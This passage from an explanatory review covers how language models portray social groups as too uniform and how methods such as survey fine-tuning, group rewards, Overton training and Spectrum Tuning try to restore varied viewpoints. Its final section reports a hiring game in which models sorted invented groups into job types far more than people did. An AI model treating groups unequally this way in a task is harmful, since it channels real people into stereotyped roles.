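None of this shows whether the descriptions are varied enough. If a group splits 60–40, descriptions of 70–30 and 50–50 both have a total variation distance of 0.1, although the first understates disagreement and the second overstates it. Meister and colleagues also averaged their results over groups. Comparing the spread of described answers with that of real ones, separately for Black and White respondents, would show whether describing a group's answers avoids portraying subordinate groups as more alike.

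### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses the advantage of having a model describe a distribution rather than sample from it. The model lists answers with their probabilities, and software can then draw one at random.

Post-training favours typical responses, and the method may work by changing which response is typical. The typical response to a request for one sport is a popular sport, while the typical response to a request for five sports with probabilities is a list, which has to include some less popular ones.

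The gain can be large. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested eight prompts, including one with step-by-step reasoning, that asked for one answer at a time on five artificial tasks. The average distance from the target was at least 0.43 for every prompt. Asking for a list of examples or for probabilities reduced it to 0.03. On the 100 OpinionQA questions, verbalized sampling did about as well as the direct description that had more than halved the error.

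That test covered the American public as a whole, so it shows that variety increased overall, but not whether it increased within subordinate groups. Researchers could use the same method to ask for several stories about Hispanic women, with a probability for each. But if all five stories the model lists are about overcoming hardship, choosing one at random will still produce a story about overcoming hardship.

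Describing a group's answers one question at a time also doesn't show how one person's answers relate to each other. If software draws each answer separately from the group's percentages, a simulated person's view on taxes is unrelated to their view on climate policy. Respondents simulated in the usual way have the opposite problem, because their opinions are too consistent with one another.

When researchers need an answer from each persona, the same paper suggests varying the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls. Doing so reduced the error by 21 per cent, from 0.46 to about 0.36. However, much of the added variety may come from the order effects that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat as a fault. Two simulated Black women might disagree only because they saw the options in different orders. Such disagreement increases variety without representing any real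 difference between members of a group.

### Life stories and interviews

A longer description can give a model more details to distinguish one member of a group from another. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) compared several kinds of life story with ordinary demographic profiles. For one kind, the model wrote a short biography to fit each profile. For another, called Anthology, the model wrote 400 life stories without a profile, and the researchers then matched each story to a respondent whose demographics seemed to fit. The Anthology stories don't start from a group label, although the model still writes them.

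Life stories made the links between opinions more realistic, but on the open model Qwen3.8-27B they did so mainly by making answers more random. Bang and colleagues measured this with test–retest reliability, the correlation between two answers by the same simulated person:

reliability = variance between persons / (variance between persons + average variance within a person)

This measure, like the repeated questions that Murthy and colleagues used, separates lasting differences between people from random answers. Simulated people with life stories reached 33 to 59 per cent of the reliability of human participants who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart.

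The researchers then sharpened the answer probabilities, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature, until the simulated people were about as consistent as real ones. Most of the advantage disappeared. The error in the correlations between opinions was 2.54 with demographic profiles and 2.29 with biographies written to fit those profiles. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10. These results cover the whole sample and the political parties within it, but are not broken down by race or gender.

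Researchers can also prompt a model with interviews of real people instead of invented stories. Bang and colleagues cite Park and colleagues (2026) as evidence that simulations based on interviews are more faithful to real respondents. Of these prompting methods, this is the clearest way to restore variety within a subordinate group, because differences between two Black women's interviews come from the women themselves. But it works only if researchers have interviewed members of the group and the model uses what makes each person distinctive. Detail alone may not be enough, since the Baltimore study's simulated residents varied too little despite their long profiles.

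### Latent-predisposition personas

Bang and colleagues' own method adds stable differences between simulated people without using anyone's interview or individual answers. Each persona starts with an ordinary profile that covers age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The software then draws three further characteristics at random:

- how closely the person follows politics
- how much they care about each of six values, such as tradition and security
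- whether they are more liberal or more conservative than people with similar politics on each issue in the survey

People who follow politics closely get no deviations on particular issues, while those who rarely follow it get many. This reflects a long-standing finding in political science that most people form opinions issue by issue, and only the politically engaged hold consistent sets of opinions.

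The software next sharpens the answer probabilities so that each persona answers consistently. Finally, it adjusts all the answers to match published survey results, either for the whole population or separately for Democrats, independents and Republicans.

The researchers tested the method on three American surveys. Before any adjustment, ordinary personas exaggerated the links between unrelated opinions by a factor of 1.6 to 4.6. The factor was largest for GPT-6.1-Sol, whose answers also varied less than half as much within each party as people's did.

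The main comparison used two open models and set every method to 90 per cent of human reliability. The new personas had the lowest correlation error in all six combinations of model and survey. The best competing method's error exceeded the error between two human samples, and the new personas removed 18 to 66 per cent of that excess. On Qwen, 7.4 per cent of their answers switched sides when the researchers asked again, compared with 8.1 per cent for people and 15 to 18 per cent for the other methods. Personas with extra details about hobbies and routines did worse, so the gain did not come from longer prompts.

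With GPT-6.1-Sol, the new personas had a lower error than ordinary ones when the researchers adjusted the answers to match the whole population (2.47 against 3.91), but a higher error when they adjusted the answers by party (2.22 against 1.91). The model applied each stated deviation too rigidly to every question on the issue. With the open models, stating deviations on some issues did not improve results on the issues that the persona left out.

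This success gives limited support to the idea that models already contain the missing variety, because the deviations come from a random number generator and the adjustment takes the spread of answers within each party from real survey tables. When the researchers skipped the prompt and shifted the answer probabilities directly by the same random amounts, Qwen did nearly as well (1.74 against 1.65 with the full method). Gemma did much worse (2.46 against 1.70), which suggests that this model helped turn the stated differences into coherent sets of opinions.

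Bang and colleagues report results within parties, but none by race or gender. Their method draws random characteristics from the same distribution for every racial group, so it adds similar variation to each, whether or not the real groups are equally varied. Where a survey publishes results for each racial group, researchers could adjust the answers by race, as Bang and colleagues did by party. This would give simulated Black respondents a realistic spread of answers to those questions, but the information would come from the survey rather than the model.

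## Training models for diverse viewpoints

Prompting can only bring out what a model has already learned, and the prompts that worked best took much of their variety from surveys, interviews or random numbers. Further training can put such information into the model. The broader goal is pluralistic alignment, which means designing models to serve or represent people with different values and opinions. Researchers don't all want the same thing from such a model, so a method that meets one standard can fail another.

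### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three forms of pluralism:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, usually in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A steerable model adopts a particular view, value or group's perspective on request.
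- A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

A question from Pew's polls shows how they differ. Pew asked Americans what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education, for the sake of future generations. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports that 53.8 per cent called it a top priority, 34.0 per cent called it important but not a top priority, 8.2 per cent called it a lower priority and 3.9 per cent said it should not be done.

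An Overton model would generate a short essay giving the case for each position. A steerable model would generate an argument against the spending if a user asked for the view of someone who wants a smaller federal government. If a user put the question to a distributional model 1,000 times, about 538 of the answers would be "a top priority" and about 39 would be "should not be done."

The Overton model cannot simulate a population because it writes essentially the same essay every time, so its probability of differentiation is near zero, compared with 0.59 for the real answers. The distributional model fails as an adviser because a user who asks once gets only one view, with a 4 per cent chance that it is the case against the spending. A model that matches the national shares is impossible to steer if it gives those same shares for every group. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model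 may not be able to meet all three standards, and recommend choosing among them according to the use.

Overton pluralism needs someone to judge which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. They suggest polling people and setting a minimum level of support. The view that the education spending should not go ahead would meet a minimum of 3 per cent but not 5 per cent. The choice of minimum matters most for small groups. If a group makes up 4 per cent of the population, a view held by all its members and nobody else would fall short of a 5 per cent minimum.

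A low minimum causes the opposite problem, false balance, where a fringe view gets as much space as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues propose that the model state how much support each view has, although they note that current models do this poorly. They also argue that presenting several views is fairer than presenting only one, even if the selection is never completely neutral.

Users who can steer a model may ask only for views they already hold, and so become more convinced of them. In favour of steering, Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model fixed to one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. Users can also ask a steerable model for their opponents' best arguments. It is unclear whether they would, because researchers have mostly evaluated these models against surveys or lists of views, without tracking how users' beliefs change.

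Models perhaps should not reproduce every view faithfully. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) estimated how much weight past German credit decisions gave to each fact about an applicant. Personal status and sex together counted about as much as housing or property, and being a foreign worker counted only slightly less. A model that copied these weights exactly would copy any discrimination in them. The five models they tested gave these attributes less weight by default, and mostly did not adopt the historical weights even when the prompt described them.

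### Fine-tuning on survey answers

The most direct way to make a model distributional is to train it on surveys. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a group and a multiple-choice question, then measured the probability the models assigned to each answer's letter. They trained the models to bring these probabilities closer to the shares of the group that had actually chosen each answer. The loss they used, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the part of the likelihood loss described earlier that depends on the model. It is zero only when the two distributions match, so it strongly discourages a model from treating a divided group as unanimous. Some earlier researchers had trained models only on each group's most common answer, which would teach them to make this mistake.

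The training data, SubPOP, pair 3,229 Pew questions with the answers of 22 American groups, for about 70,000 examples. Suh and colleagues tested the models on OpinionQA, whose questions came from other Pew surveys, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the groups' real answers, where lower is better.

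| Method | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-3-70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of real people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning made a small model more accurate than a prompted model ten times its size, but the small model's error was still about three times the difference between samples of real people.

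One objection is that a model trained to link groups with opinions will learn stereotypes more thoroughly. Sorensen and colleagues themselves warn that steering towards broadly defined groups can hide differences among their members. Training on the full range of answers partly addresses this, because a model that learns a 60–40 split also learns that four in ten members disagree with the majority. But the group label is still the only information the model has about a person. If an assistant guessed a user's group and tailored its advice accordingly, it would be making assumptions about an individual, even if its percentages for the group were accurate. Suh and colleagues recommend a narrower use for their models, helping researchers pilot surveys and decide which groups to sample more heavily.

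A distributional model will also repeat a harmful opinion as often as the population expresses it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could restrict the answers to a reasonable range. But the model would then no longer match the population, and someone would again have to decide what is reasonable.

### New questions, topics and groups

Jo fine-tuned Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model, on 70 per cent of the OpinionQA questions to test how far the training carries over to unseen questions. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.13 on the unseen questions and 0.12 on the training questions, compared with 0.22 across the dataset before training. The model did almost as well on the unseen questions as on the training questions, so it had learned something more general than the particular answers.

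Jo then trained the model on one topic at a time, such as religion, gender or the environment, and tested it on the others. The model improved in almost every combination. Training on politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions, and Jo concludes that the benefit depends on how closely the topics are related.

Part of this improvement may occur because training on any topic teaches the model to spread its probabilities more widely, even if it learns nothing about the other topics. Choosing one better temperature for all the questions, without any fine-tuning, had already reduced the distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Comparing each fine-tuned model with the original at its best temperature would separate this effect from any learning about the other topics.

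The training also had side effects. Fine-tuning on opinion questions made the model worse at a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In another experiment, Jo trained it on questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which come with the answers of 100 people. The model's short answers moved closer to the human distribution, but its stories became more repetitive, with more of them about a girl in a village. It also cut off about a third of its stories and left jokes without punchlines.

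Jo did not test groups that were absent from the training data, but Suh and colleagues report that their training also improved predictions for such groups. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, address new combinations of familiar characteristics. They train a small set of extra weights for each characteristic, such as an age band or a country, and add together the sets that describe a person. With two genders, six age bands and 60 countries, this takes 68 sets plus one shared by everyone, compared with 720 if each combination had its own set.

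On the World Values Survey, Cao and colleagues' version of Llama-3.1-8B had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.181 from people's answers, compared with 0.247 for the best competing method and 0.361 for persona prompts. The mathematical case for adding the sets assumes that characteristics act independently once the question and answer are fixed. Under this assumption, if being a woman doubles the odds of an answer and being over 65 triples them, women over 65 should have six times the odds. Cao and colleagues train the sets together, which may correct some of the error, but an opinion that only older women hold would still be hard to represent, as would one that only Black women hold if the method used race and gender. Sorensen and colleagues recommend testing such combinations directly.

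Survey fine-tuning did less well in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which used models fine-tuned on SubPOP to estimate three population averages. The estimates were off by 181 per cent for daily calories, 45 per cent for a question comparing living standards with those of one's parents, and 33 per cent for a question about Supreme Court justices. The calorie question was nothing like the training data, but the other two came from Pew. Prompting with demographic details gave similar errors on those two, at 48 and 31 per cent.

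The researchers then used 100 human answers to correct each estimate:

corrected average = λ × (average simulated answer) + average of (y − λŷ) over the 100 people

Here y is a person's real answer, ŷ is the model's prediction for that person and λ sets how much weight the simulation gets. With a well-chosen λ, the errors fell to between 3 and 4 per cent. But the estimate was less than 2 per cent more precise than one based on the 100 people alone, so almost all the accuracy came from their answers. The correction also adjusts only the average and leaves the simulated answers as uniform as before.

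### Rewards for separate groups

Ordinary preference training fits one reward to everyone's choices, which lets a large group outweigh a small one. Developers could fit a reward to each group instead, but this normally takes many comparisons, and small groups supply few. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, addressed this by training a separate network to infer a group's preferences from a few examples:

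1. The language model turns each survey question, paired with one possible answer, into an embedding.
2. The researchers attach the share of a group that chose that answer.
3. They pick a group at random, show the network the shares for some questions and hide the rest.
4. The network predicts the hidden shares, and training reduces its errors.

After training on many groups, the network can use a few answers from a new group to predict that group's other answers without further training. Zhao and colleagues tested the network with two language models on 22 American groups and 14 countries. On average, it beat the best competing method by 7.1 per cent for the American groups and 8.4 per cent for the countries.

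This approach relies less on stereotypes than a persona prompt does, because the network works from a group's actual answers. It can also treat a single person as a group. However, someone still has to collect those first answers. The experiments only tested predictions of survey responses, so developers would have to use the predictions as a reward to change what a model writes.

Separate rewards leave open what a model should do when groups disagree and everyone gets the same answer. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, favours the group that is worst off. It sorts raters into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward r_g to each group g, and trains the model to maximise

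min over g of Σ π(y) r_g(y)

where π(y) is the probability of answer y. The method also keeps the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that runs from maximising the average to protecting the worst off. For people with positive rewards r_i, it is

w = (average of r_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

An α of 0 gives the ordinary average, an α of 1 gives the geometric mean, and a very large α gives the lowest individual reward. Suppose a majority (80 per cent) and a minority (20 per cent) value two answers as follows.

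| | Majority's reward | Minority's reward | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| Answer B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.6 |

Maximising the average selects A, while the other two rules select B, which both groups find acceptable.

Protecting the worst-off group does not necessarily make a model's answers more varied. In this example, the model would always give answer B. If each group instead received a reward of 1 for its favourite answer and 0 for the other, the best policy would be to give each answer half the time, even though the groups split 80–20. Worst-group training is a way to share benefits fairly, but it should not be expected to produce a distributional model, since neither result matches the population.

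Identifying the worst-off group is also difficult. The formula that turns raters' choices into rewards uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding 5 to every reward for one group leaves its predicted choices unchanged but could make another group appear worst off. Researchers therefore need a convention for comparing groups, because the raters' choices don't determine one. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that different people's reported values may not be on the same scale.

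### Combining community models

Modular Pluralism, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps different viewpoints in separate models. Developers train several small models on text from different communities, and each model comments on the user's question. For an Overton answer, a larger model combines the comments into one response. For a distributional answer, the system weights the community models by their communities' shares of the population. Developers can add a missing community by training another small model, without changing the others.

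Jo objects that the method assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to check. A community model could itself portray the community's members as too similar, and the system would then combine several stereotypes.

Later tests suggest that Modular Pluralism is better at covering a range of views than at matching how common each one is. Suh and colleagues tested it on their survey questions and found a distance from the groups' answers of 0.285 on OpinionQA and 0.279 on the General Social Survey. Giving every option equal probability would have been closer, at 0.178 and 0.208. In a test of how well responses covered a list of views, the system did slightly better than GPT-5.4. Other researchers ran both tests with their own versions of the system, to compare it with their own methods, so its original developers might have obtained better results.

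### Reinforcement learning for Overton answers

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) introduced the coverage test in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They wanted a single small model to present several views without being told to. Their data came from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations and 218,000 perspectives on them (values, rights and duties), written by GPT-4 and reviewed by people. Fu and colleagues removed repeated perspectives and added others until each situation had at least five.

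Fu and colleagues first trained models on 16,000 example responses, each with a list of perspectives followed by a summary. They then used reinforcement learning on 12,000 examples. The model wrote several responses to each situation, and each response earned points in three ways:

- up to 1.5 points for coverage, based on the share of reference perspectives that it matched
- up to 0.3 points for uniqueness, based on how few of its own perspectives were near-duplicates
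- up to 0.2 points for following the format

An encoder determined which perspectives matched the references, and each reference could be matched only once. Training then raised the probability of responses that scored above the average for their situation. Without the uniqueness points, the model learned to match more references by writing longer and longer responses.

The first column of the table gives the percentage of responses that passed a threshold for conveying the reference perspectives. The second gives scores on OP-Bench, a benchmark with questions from other sources.

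| System | Reference perspectives | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several views | 25.6 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after Overton training | 78.1 | 0.428 |
| Modular Pluralism | 54.4 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 52.4 | 0.441 |

The trained model has an advantage in the first column because its training and test questions came from the same collection. It still improved clearly on OP-Bench, but GPT-5.4 did slightly better with only a prompt.

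This method counts a view as reasonable only if it is on the list of reference perspectives, so a model gets no coverage points for any other view, however many people hold it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that ValuePrism may be biased towards the values of majority groups, even though annotators from varied backgrounds reviewed it. The coverage score also gives every listed view the same weight. A model therefore gets as much credit for including an uncommon view as a common one, but it can't learn from the score how many people hold each view.

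### Spectrum Tuning

Most of these methods train a model for a particular kind of answer. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tried to teach the more general skill of working out, from a description and some examples, how varied the answers should be. They collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including individuals' survey answers, poems and random draws from known distributions.

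Most training examples consist of a description of the task followed by several outputs in random order. For a survey, the outputs are one person's answers to different questions. The model learns to predict each output from the description and the outputs before it. When it predicts the first one, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading probability over all the plausible outputs. As more outputs appear, it can narrow the range. About a fifth of the examples leave out the description, so that the model also learns to predict from the earlier outputs alone.

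They trained base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then compared the resulting models with the original base models and the developers' own post-trained versions. This table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' answers and people's answers on GlobalOpinionQA, which was not in the training data.

| Model | Base | Standard post-training | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
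| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |

Across seven datasets and three models, Spectrum Tuning matched the target distribution better than the base model did in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. Standard post-training did worse than the base model in 20 of the 21.

Spectrum-Tuned models match distributions only slightly better than base models, but base models are hard to use because they often ignore instructions. On 22 tasks with many correct answers, the researchers asked each model for 100 outputs and counted the different valid ones. Given only a description of the task, the base models averaged 5.8 different valid outputs, the post-trained models 11.7 and the Spectrum-Tuned models 36.7. The base models seldom gave valid outputs, and the post-trained models kept repeating the same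 ones.

Post-training can make a model far too confident in its wrong predictions about individuals. When Gemma predicted people's answers to the World Values Survey from some of their other answers, the post-trained version was right 40 per cent of the time and the Spectrum-Tuned version 43 per cent. But the post-trained version typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of less than 2 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for the Spectrum-Tuned version (geometric means calculated from the reported losses).

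Models trained with Spectrum Tuning performed about as well as base models on general tests but worse than standard assistants, and they often missed specific requirements such as a word limit. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people might need separate models for conversation and for representing varied answers. They also ask whether companies could offer models this flexible while keeping safety restrictions in place.

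### Who supplies the preferences

All these methods depend on whose answers or choices go into training. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that annotators' judgements define the "human preferences" a model learns, but managers and clients often decide which values the annotators should apply. A diverse group of annotators may therefore produce uniform data if they all follow the same instructions.

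Researchers have built two datasets to gather feedback from a wider range of people. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, contains conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models, along with their ratings. (It is unrelated to the 2026 paper with the same name.) The dataset links each person's ratings to their background and stated values, so researchers can study disagreements that pooled data would hide. Community Alignment, from 2025, contains almost 200,000 comparisons of model responses by people in five countries.

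The team behind Community Alignment found that recruiting varied people is not enough if the answers they compare are nearly the same. The reward formula shows why. Suppose that answers differ in how traditional or secular they are, that group 1 prefers secular answers and that group 2 prefers traditional ones equally strongly. If d is how much more secular answer A is than answer B, the chance of choosing A is

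P = 1 / (1 + exp(−k d))

with k = 2 for group 1 and k = −2 for group 2. When d is 1, 88 per cent of group 1 and 12 per cent of group 2 choose A, so a few comparisons reveal the disagreement. When d is 0.05, the figures are 52.5 and 47.5 per cent. Researchers would then need about 800 comparisons from each group before the difference was twice its standard error. If both answers are equally secular, no number of comparisons will reveal it.

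This can become self-perpetuating. If a model's answers are too similar, annotators have little to choose between and appear to agree, and training on their choices doesn't teach the next model to give more varied answers. To avoid this, the Community Alignment team prompted models to write sets of answers that reflected deliberately different values, so annotators could show preferences that ordinary samples would have hidden. But annotators could still choose only among the values the model had expressed, and they might have rejected a viewpoint only because the model portrayed it badly.

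### Effects on the gap between groups

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these methods narrows the gap between dominant and subordinate groups. Suh and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both used groups defined by race and sex, but their headline results are averages over all groups. Suh and colleagues report that accuracy improved consistently for groups of different sizes, but the average can improve even if the gap between two groups widens. For example, if the error fell from 0.16 to 0.08 for White Americans and from 0.18 to 0.14 for Black Americans, the average would fall from 0.17 to 0.11, but the gap would triple. These errors also don't show whether a model's answers vary too little or favour the wrong option.

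The closest available evidence is *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the answers of 74 people from a South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation and simulated the answers of the other 1,392. It then compared how personal characteristics, such as age and trust in intuition, were related to people's ability to tell true claims from false ones in the real and simulated answers. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 overall, 0.89 for men and 0.77 for women, although the margins of error for men and women overlap.

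The largest shortfall was for conservatives, at 0.40, with a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.65. They made up about 15 per cent of the simulated people, so a random training sample of 74 would include only about 11 conservatives. This suggests that training on small samples can leave some groups poorly represented even when the overall result looks good. But the measure is about how answers relate to each other and does not show whether the model made women or conservatives too alike.

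There is also little reason to assume that better survey answers will lead to more varied stories, where researchers first found homogeneity bias. Jo compared a model's responses to eight open-ended requests before and after fine-tuning on opinion questions and found no noticeable difference; the training had changed only how the model chose among answer letters.

Spectrum Tuning is a better candidate because it also trains models on free text. Its models are public, so researchers could give the story prompts from the 2024 ChatGPT experiment to the base, post-trained and Spectrum-Tuned versions of the same model. If the Spectrum-Tuned version's stories were more varied for every group but the gaps between groups stayed the same size, the method would have reduced the general narrowing without reducing homogeneity bias.

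## What a fair portrayal of a group would be

Even if developers could close the gap between groups, they would still have to decide what to aim for and how much effort the problem deserves. Both decisions depend partly on how uniform portrayals affect the people who see them. Psychologists have studied this with posters and short texts, and one team has studied it with AI-generated faces. There appear to be no such experiments with stories written by language models, where Lee and colleagues found the bias in 2024.

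### Posters, photographs and job applications

In *Increasing perceived variability reduces prejudice and discrimination*, Brauer and Er-rafiy (2011) argue that people find it hard to dislike a whole group whose members seem very different from one another. If so, making a group's members seem more varied should reduce prejudice against it. They tested this in four experiments with students in France.

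One experiment simulated hiring. Some of the 129 participants looked at photographs of eight Arab people and wrote about how those people differed. Others wrote about what the same people had in common, and a control group saw no photographs. Everyone then read four CVs and chose two candidates to interview. The strongest CV had a French name for half the participants and an Arab name for the rest. The table shows how many participants invited that candidate.

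| Task before reading the CVs | French name | Arab name |
|---|---|---|
| Writing about differences | 96% | 96% |
| Writing about similarities | 96% | 64% |
| No photographs | 95% | 67% |

Writing about differences removed the discrimination, but participants who wrote about similarities discriminated no more than the control group did. They also saw Arabs as no more uniform (13.6 and 13.5 on a 28-point scale of perceived variability, compared with 19.6 after writing about differences). The experiment is therefore evidence that varied portrayals help, but not that uniform portrayals do further harm among people who already think a group is uniform.

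Another experiment varied only how much a group's members differed. Teams of three students saw answers supposedly written by three Chinese students in the next room. The average answer to each question was the same, but the three answers were either close together or far apart. Participants then shared out money and equipment, and favoured their own team less when the Chinese students' answers were far apart. Brauer and Er-rafiy left out one outlying team, and including it would have weakened the result.

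In a third experiment, a woman who looked Arab dropped the contents of her bag in front of each participant. She was helped by 19 of the 21 participants who had earlier sat in a room with a poster about the diversity of Arabs, and by 13 of the 22 who had sat with a poster about fruit and vegetables. Because the groups were so small, the difference of 31 percentage points has a margin of error of about 24 points.

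In *Modifying perceived variability*, Er-rafiy and Brauer (2013) tested similar posters in four more experiments. The original version showed 12 Arab people of different ages and described some of them in a word or two, such as "optimistic" or "stingy". In the largest experiment, a version showing only young people hung in four high schools for two weeks, while four similar schools had no poster. About two weeks after the posters came down, 1,012 pupils filled in a questionnaire. Prejudice was 0.91 standard deviations lower in the poster schools, and 64 per cent of their pupils signed a petition against discrimination, compared with 31 per cent in the other schools.

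The school experiment is weaker than its size suggests. The researchers formed four pairs of schools and randomly chose one school in each pair to get the poster, but they analysed the results as if they had assigned 48 classes separately. Four pairs allow only 16 possible allocations, so even if every poster school had done better than its partner, a result that one-sided in either direction would occur by chance 12.5 per cent of the time (2 in 16). The teachers also knew the aim of the study, and pupils who remembered the poster answered no differently from those who did not. A difference between the schools that had nothing to do with the poster could produce the same pattern.

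A later experiment with 486 university students avoided this problem by assigning 24 classes at random and using the class as the unit of analysis. A week after seeing the poster about diversity, students averaged 13.3 on the prejudice scale. The average was 18.2 after a poster with the same faces and a slogan against discrimination but no personal descriptions, and 18.5 after the poster about fruit and vegetables. Varied faces were apparently not enough to reduce prejudice without information about the people. If stories work the same way, changing only the characters' names and looks would do little.

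This finding has little independent support. Two studies by Er-rafiy and Brauer (2010) used very similar designs, so they add little to the later work by the same researchers. *Perceived Variability as a Video-Media Prejudice Reduction Intervention* (Hsieh, Faulkner and Wickes, 2022) reports two preregistered experiments, one in the field and one online, in which a video meant to raise perceived variability did not reduce prejudice. People who perceived more variety in a group tended to be less prejudiced, but the correlation was weak, and weaker still in the larger online experiment. The video was new, so these were not exact replications, but the results still give reason to doubt that a poster had an effect of almost a full standard deviation.

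### AI-generated faces and their viewers

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) tested Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, for homogeneity bias. The researchers generated 1,000 images for each of six racial groups and compared them using face embeddings. White faces were the least alike and Middle Eastern faces the most alike. The average cosine similarity among Middle Eastern faces was 0.61, which fell to 0.41 after they fine-tuned the model on more varied photographs. As with text, part of the gap between groups could come from the encoder that produces the embeddings, if it distinguishes some groups' faces better than others'.

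The team then asked Americans what percentage of Middle Eastern men have beards, after showing some of them six images of Middle Eastern men. Compared with people who saw no images, those who saw six bearded men from the original program gave higher estimates, and those who saw men with varied facial hair from the fine-tuned version gave lower ones. An experiment about women and head coverings had the same result. It made no significant difference whether participants believed that an AI or an artist had made the images.

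This is direct evidence that uniform AI output can change what people believe about a group. But the belief was about beards, and participants stated it minutes after describing the facial hair in each image. The experiments did not measure dislike or unfair treatment.

Estimates can also shift without any prejudice. A viewer who has met ten Middle Eastern men, six of them bearded, might count each image as one more man. Six bearded images would then raise the viewer's estimate of the share with beards from 60 to 75 per cent (12 out of 16), while three bearded and three clean-shaven ones would lower it to 56 per cent (9 out of 16). A lower estimate isn't necessarily better, because AlDahoul and colleagues judged bias by comparing estimates with those of people who saw no images, not with the real share of men who have beards.

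Two other experiments show that biased output can influence people's decisions, but neither isolates the effect of portraying a group's members as alike. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that 528 people choosing job candidates with help from simulated models followed the models' racial preferences. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports that people made less biased choices when fewer of the available images were stereotypical.

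### How far a gap of 0.33 is from a measured harm

On the registered measure, ChatGPT's largest race gap was 0.33 standard deviations of similarity across pairs of texts. The poster's 0.91 is in standard deviations of prejudice across people, so the two figures don't show that the bias is about a third as powerful as the poster.

The gap can cause harm through readers' beliefs only if readers detect the difference in similarity. A reader who judged similarity exactly as the encoder does, and who read two stories about each of two groups, all from the same prompt, would correctly pick the more uniform group 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. With ten stories per group, the figure would rise to 83 per cent if pairs that share a story have a correlation of 0.1. A teacher collecting stories for a class might therefore notice the pattern, but someone who asks for a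 single story could not.

Casual users encounter the stock theme of hardship, which was far more common in ChatGPT's texts about African Americans than in those about White Americans. This difference in content probably matters more for such users than how similar the texts are to one another.

The next steps are to show that such stories change how varied a group seems, and that this changes how people treat its members. The first has not been tested with text, and the evidence on the second is mixed. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) argues that small, short-lived effects of films and other visual media could add up because people see so much of them. The effects of AI-generated stories could also add up, or each could fade before people read the next story.

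One objection to judging the bias only by its effect on readers is that a person may have reason to complain about a false picture of her group even if nobody treats her worse because of it. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that people who see such pictures of themselves may feel alienated and misunderstood, though they infer this from psychological theory and did not test it.

### A hiring game with invented groups

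*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer case of unequal treatment. The researchers, at Princeton and the University of Chicago, had models fill jobs in a fictional city. In each of 40 rounds, a model chose one of four candidates, each from a different group (Tufa, Aima, Reku or Weki), and was then told whether the hire had succeeded. Every candidate had a 90 per cent chance of success at every job, but the models were not told this.

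The jobs fell into four types, such as those demanding both competence and warmth (a doctor) or neither (a janitor). The researchers measured how far each group ended up in particular types of job:

stratification = 2 − average entropy of a group's jobs, in bits

A score of 0 means every group is spread evenly over the four job types, and 2 means each group holds only one type. Fair random assignment scored 0.25 rather than 0 because each group gets only about ten jobs per game. People scored 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. Measured by entropy, a typical group effectively had 3.4 job types under random assignment, 2.2 when people did the hiring and 1.5 when models did.

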